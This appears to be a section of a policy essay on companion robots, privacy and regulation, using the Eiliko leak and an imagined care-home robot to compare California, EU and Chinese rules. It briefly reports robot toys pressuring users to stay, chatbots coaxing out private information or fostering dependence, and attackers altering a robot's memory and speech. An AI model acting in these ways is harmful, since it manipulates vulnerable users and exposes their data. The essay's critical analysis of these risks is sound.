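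The case that a body increases exposure is stronger for the collection of data, but much of it depends on the microphone. A chat window wouldn't have recorded a crying baby, but a smart speaker could have. A camera makes a bigger difference, especially one that can move around. For that reason, the vacuum and the butler seem more invasive than Eiliko in one respect, even though they are far worse at listening.

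A robot's size and shape also affect where its microphone goes. Eiliko can hang from a bag, so a child can take it to school or to a friend's house, where it might pick up the voices of people who have never heard of Energize Lab. Phones go to those places too, but a school that bans phones might not think to ban a bag charm, and a child too young for a phone can still own a robot. This is a guess about how people use Eiliko, and the figures from the leak don't show where the conversations happened.

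In Creative Bloq's *Forget Labubus…I just discovered the Eiliko and I NEED one*, the writer calls the robot "adorable" and vows not to rest until getting one. Wanting a robot isn't the same as trusting it to keep secrets, and none of these cases measured that trust. A cute face may still make buyers less suspicious. Bondu's price, safety page and certifications first reassured Thacker, and an app could have any of these. Miko likewise pointed to a kidSAFE certificate when the senators asked about children's privacy law.

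A robot's body might matter most once someone else has taken control of it. The senators' letter to Miko cites tests by PIRG in which the robot sometimes expressed disappointment when a user had to leave, partly by shaking, whereas a chatbot could express it only in words. If an attacker could trigger movements as well as speech, a false story about a child's parents might be more frightening from a robot than from a screen. The reports on Eiliko describe only changes to its memory and speech, so this remains a possibility. Testing it on children would be hard to justify, but researchers could ask adults how believable they find the same harmless falsehood from a robot, a speaker and a chat window.

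## Laws and design measures for robots that hear private matters

To prevent another exposure like Eiliko's, a government could regulate the robot itself, its conversations, or its dealings with particular users, such as children. By December 2026, lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China had tried all three. Few of their rules depend on whether an assistant has a body. That fits the evidence fairly well, since experiments haven't shown that a body reliably makes people trust an assistant more or tell it more.

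An invented example helps show where the rules differ. A talking robot sits in the lounge of a care home where some residents have dementia. It asks residents about their day, remembers what they say about their families, and stores the conversations on servers in another country.

### Toys that contain a chatbot

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed a ban on making or selling toys that include a companion chatbot, the rule that most clearly depends on the chatbot having a body. It should take effect on January 1, 2027, since most California laws take effect on the January 1 after they are signed, and it lapses in 2031. The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. A company could therefore offer eight-year-olds a chatbot in a tablet app, subject to rules on what it says, but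 couldn't sell them a teddy bear with the same chatbot inside.

This distinction looks arbitrary if the danger lies in the words, since a plush toy and a tablet could say the same things. The better defence is that children use plush toys at a younger age and with less supervision. That defence holds even if children trust a bear no more than a tablet.

The word "marketed" should make the ban apply to sellers who promote a toy for three-year-olds while listing it for ages 16 to 18. The definition of a companion chatbot may be easier to avoid, because it requires the ability to sustain a relationship across several interactions. A manufacturer could argue that a toy with no memory from one day to the next doesn't qualify, although it could still tell a child where to find matches. Parents can keep toys they already own, since the ban covers possession only with intent to sell.

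Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 867 would ban all toys that include companion chatbots* objected that an earlier version of the bill, which covered products for anyone under 18, would also ban tutoring tools. Legislators lowered the age to 16, which only partly answers the objection. The foundation also argued that a temporary ban just postpones the question of what a safe toy would be. Supporters accept that the ban is a pause, and a California State Senate press release describes it as time for lawmakers to modernise the rules. The pause's value will depend on whether anyone uses it to test the toys.

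The EU will allow such toys, but its new toy regulation requires manufacturers to assess their safety. Where appropriate, the assessment must consider the risks of digitally connected toys, including risks to mental health, according to Bureau Veritas, a testing company. The rules apply only to toys placed on the market from August 2030, and older ones can stay on sale indefinitely. The regulation also covers only toys for children under 14, according to Cristal Standards (2025). A doll made for an 80-year-old is therefore not a toy under either law, even if it looks like one, and the care-home robot is not a toy either.

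### Rules that follow the conversation

California's general law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, applies whatever device the chatbot runs on. *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they don't sustain a relationship and aren't likely to provoke an emotional response. A smart speaker that remembers its owner's divorce and asks how she is coping could therefore lose the exemption, even though it has no face.

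Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicidal content and to refer users to a crisis service if they mention suicide. They must also tell users that the chatbot isn't human, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. A body can remove this second protection, because hardly anyone would mistake a plastic robot for a human. The robot's operator probably doesn't have to give the notice, whereas the operator of a chatbot with a convincing voice on the phone might. A care-home resident with dementia could well believe that the robot is a person, but the notice would still probably not be required, because the test is whether a reasonable person would be misled.

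The EU's AI Act has imposed a similar duty since August 2, 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt. It also makes an exception where the fact is obvious, but under its preamble, providers should take account of people who are vulnerable because of age or disability if the system is meant for them. A maker selling robots to European care homes would therefore be unwise to rely on the exception.

China has gone furthest in regulating emotional conversation. Its measures on human-like interactive services took effect on July 15, 2026, and cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation of the measures, lists text, images, audio and video among the forms such a service can take, but doesn't mention bodies. 段, 王 and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*,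 explain that China covers the physical safety of humanoid robots in separate standards.

Several of the measures address problems described in earlier sections. Providers must not generate content that coaxes or tricks people into revealing private information, as the data-collecting chatbots did. They must not flatter users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly without prolonging the conversation, which would rule out toys that plead with a child to stay. A company that closes its service must warn users in advance.

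Providers also have to encrypt conversations, let users copy and delete them, and get separate consent before training models on sensitive personal information. For older people, they must display safety risks prominently and answer requests for help. According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*, the draft would also have stopped services from simulating an older user's relatives or acquaintances. The final version bans virtual relatives only for minors, so companies can still offer older users robots that imitate a relative, such as a dead spouse.

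The fines are small. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the highest, for violations that harm someone's life or health, at about $30,000. The power to shut a service down probably matters more to a large company.

### Rules that depend on the user

The AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities has applied since February 2025. As the law firm Wiggin quotes it, the ban covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". It applies only if the system also materially distorts someone's behaviour, whether or not its maker intended that, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

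It would be hard to show that a companion robot meets those conditions. The case would be strong if the care-home robot told a confused resident that it would "die" unless she paid for an upgrade, and she spent her savings. If she merely came to prefer the robot to the other residents, it would be much less clear that her behaviour had been distorted or that she had suffered significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines also require the distortion to go beyond lawful persuasion, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. Persuasion is likely to be lawful if the system is open about what it does and allows people to give free and informed consent, but such consent is difficult for someone who won't remember the explanation.

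Loneliness isn't on the list of vulnerabilities. A lonely woman of 85 may qualify because of her age, but a lonely man of 40 would need some other ground, even if the robot exploits his loneliness in the same way.

The Act also treats systems that infer emotions from biometric data, such as a face or tone of voice, as high-risk. The National Law Review reports that in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for most stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. Software that infers from a transcript that someone "feels isolated" would fall outside this category because it doesn't use biometric data. Eiliko's profiles came from conversations, so this part of the Act might not have covered them.

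US federal law mainly protects children. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information online from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has enforced it against makers of talking devices and toys. In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million over claims that it kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely and undermined parents' requests to delete them. In 2025, the FTC acted against Apitor, a maker of robot toys, because its phone app, rather than the robots themselves, let a Chinese company collect children's locations without parental consent.

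GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) describes a California law on companion chatbots used by children under 18. From July 1, 2027, these chatbots must have memory of past conversations switched off unless a parent changes the setting. Operators will have to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, claiming a special relationship with the child, or discouraging breaks. They also can't sell children's information. The law applies to any form of chatbot.

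The new law deletes the existing duties towards users known to be minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break. If that deletion takes effect in January, as is usual, neither the old rules nor the new ones will require such reminders for six months. The law also introduces independent safety audits, but until 2032 it exempts operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which would include most companies that make talking toys.

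### The robot in the care home

| Rules | What they would require | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and data protection law | A lawful basis for handling residents' data, stricter conditions for health information, safeguards for storage abroad, and no harmful exploitation of age or disability | How much emotional dependence is acceptable |
| California's companion chatbot law | A suicide protocol, and a notice if a reasonable person would think the robot was human | How long the company keeps adults' conversations, and in which country |
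| China's measures on human-like services | Emergency contacts, risk warnings, encryption, options to delete chats, and reminders | Storage abroad, and whether foreign providers have to comply |

The EU rules deal most directly with storage abroad, through general data protection law, not robot-specific rules. To store data in another country, the company needs either an official decision that the country protects data adequately or another safeguard, usually a standard contract. A contract doesn't secure a server that has been left open, though. Since August 2025, EU rules on radio equipment have required internet-connected devices to include safeguards for personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to apply from December 2027, also covers the remote processing a product depends on, which matters because Eiliko's problem was on the company's servers.

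The robot's maker would face the most detailed duties in China if it were a Chinese company. Latham & Watkins think China's measures are unlikely to apply to providers based offshore, so a foreign company that ran the whole service from outside the country might not have to follow the measures that protect older users. Storing data abroad wouldn't by itself exempt a Chinese provider, and China has separate laws on exporting personal data.

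These measures are also written for services with an identifiable user. Providers must make an agreement with each user and ask for their age and an emergency contact. But a robot in a lounge hears whoever sits down, including a visitor who mentions her sister's drinking. The measures also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and if three residents talk to the robot in turn for an hour each, it isn't clear whether any of them should hear it.

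California's new children's law could affect these residents by accident. An operator that doesn't determine users' ages has to extend the children's protections to everyone. From July 2027, a maker that took this route would have to steer its robot away from encouraging an 88-year-old woman to rely on it for emotional support. The maker could switch the robot's memory back on once it actually knew that she was an adult. California's companion chatbot laws have no protections specifically for old people.

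### Keeping less of what people say

Designers can reduce the harm from disclosure without changing what people disclose. If a robot processes speech itself and never sends it to the company, a leak from the company's servers can't expose it. If the robot transcribes speech but sends the transcript to a language model on the company's servers, the transcript could still leak. To prevent this, either the model has to run on the robot too, or the company has to delete each transcript as soon as the model has replied. A model small enough to run on a cheap robot will usually give worse answers than one in a data centre. Someone who steals the robot could also get any conversations stored on it.

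Short retention periods limit what a single leak can reveal. If a resident talks to the robot every day for a year, deleting conversations after 30 days leaves about 30 of them on the server instead of 365. This helps much less if the software keeps a profile summarising all 365, so the profile has to expire as well. The robot will then forget details that some users want it to remember, such as their grandchildren's names. A reasonable compromise might be to keep those details and delete sensitive ones, such as family quarrels, though software would sometimes misclassify them.

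Safety rules, however, can require operators to keep records. Under California's new law, an operator that knows a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with a chatbot must keep the relevant records for at least three years. These records may be needed as evidence, but they are also among the most damaging to leak. It would be safer to store them apart from the ordinary database and let few people open them than to apply one retention period to everything.

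A light that shows when a microphone or camera is on helps only if people notice it. Portnoff and colleagues (2015) tested the indicator lights on laptop webcams in *Somebody's Watching Me?*. Fewer than half of the participants noticed the light while working on the computer, and only 5% did while doing a paper task in front of the computer. A robot could give a more noticeable signal with its body, for instance by closing its eyes and lowering its head when it stops recording. That would be worse than no signal if the microphone or camera stayed on, as with the toy that took photos in a mode meant to prevent them. The signal should therefore depend on the power to the sensor, not on software that can fail or that an intruder can change.

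A robot could also interrupt people who start to share something private. If a resident begins to describe a dispute over her will, it might warn her that other people can read the conversation and ask whether she wants to go on. This protects only what she says next, because the robot has to process her words to recognise that they are sensitive. Interrupting someone who mentions suicide could be dangerous, and both California and China require a helpful response in that case. China's distinction between drawing out private information and receiving it seems more useful, because the robot can listen to a resident who brings up her will without asking what is in it.

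### Reminders, warnings and the privacy paradox

Reminders that a companion is a machine are popular with lawmakers, but those based on time will miss most users. China requires one after two hours of continuous use, and people who talk to a robot in short exchanges through the day, as ElliQ's users in New York do, would never reach that. China also requires a reminder when a provider notices signs of excessive dependence. This makes more sense, but a provider has to watch users fairly closely to notice those signs.

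Such reminders also probably wouldn't make people more careful. People held back from the virtual interviewer Ellie when they thought a person was listening, so telling a care-home resident "I'm only a machine" might encourage her to confide. A notice that staff or contractors can read the conversation would address the actual privacy risk and would probably change what people say more than the reminder would.

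Telling people how reliable a robot is has had mixed results. People followed the evacuation robot even after hearing that it was broken, but in the later treasure hunt, people trusted a robot less after it explained its faults. This suggests that a general label such as "may make mistakes" will have little effect. A medication robot should instead tell users what information it can't access, such as whether a doctor changed the dose yesterday.

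Even people who understand the privacy risk may use the robot anyway. *The Robot Privacy Paradox* (Lutz and Tamò-Larrieux, 2020) surveyed people about social robots. Respondents worried most about how manufacturers would protect their data, and less about physical intrusion or other people spying on them through the robot. But the benefits they expected explained their intention to use a robot better than these concerns did.

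The survey measured intentions, so it can't show what people would tell a robot at home. The result isn't necessarily a paradox, because someone can dislike a risk and still accept it for companionship. A company therefore can't treat a purchase as proof that the buyer is happy with its data practices. A purchase is even weaker evidence of what the care home's residents think, because the manager chose the robot for their lounge.

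The main objection to warnings is that they could make confiding less helpful. People with nobody else to tell have the most to lose if a robot keeps reminding them that it doesn't care or that strangers might be listening. Some evidence supports part of this worry. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact*, Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by humans, but that people felt less heard when they knew a reply came from AI. A reminder could therefore take away some of the comfort without reducing disclosure, which would be the worst combination.

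One reply is that comfort based on a false belief can be lost later. A resident who learns from her son that the company kept everything she told the robot may stop talking to anyone about her troubles. This justifies telling people the truth, but not interrupting them every few minutes to repeat it. A short explanation before the first conversation, repeated at calmer times for people who forget, would interfere less than a warning while someone is confiding.

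The objection also applies much less to measures that don't need the user's attention. Deleting a transcript or keeping it off the company's servers doesn't make anyone feel less heard. It protects residents even if they forget the warning, and it reduces the risks they need to be warned about.
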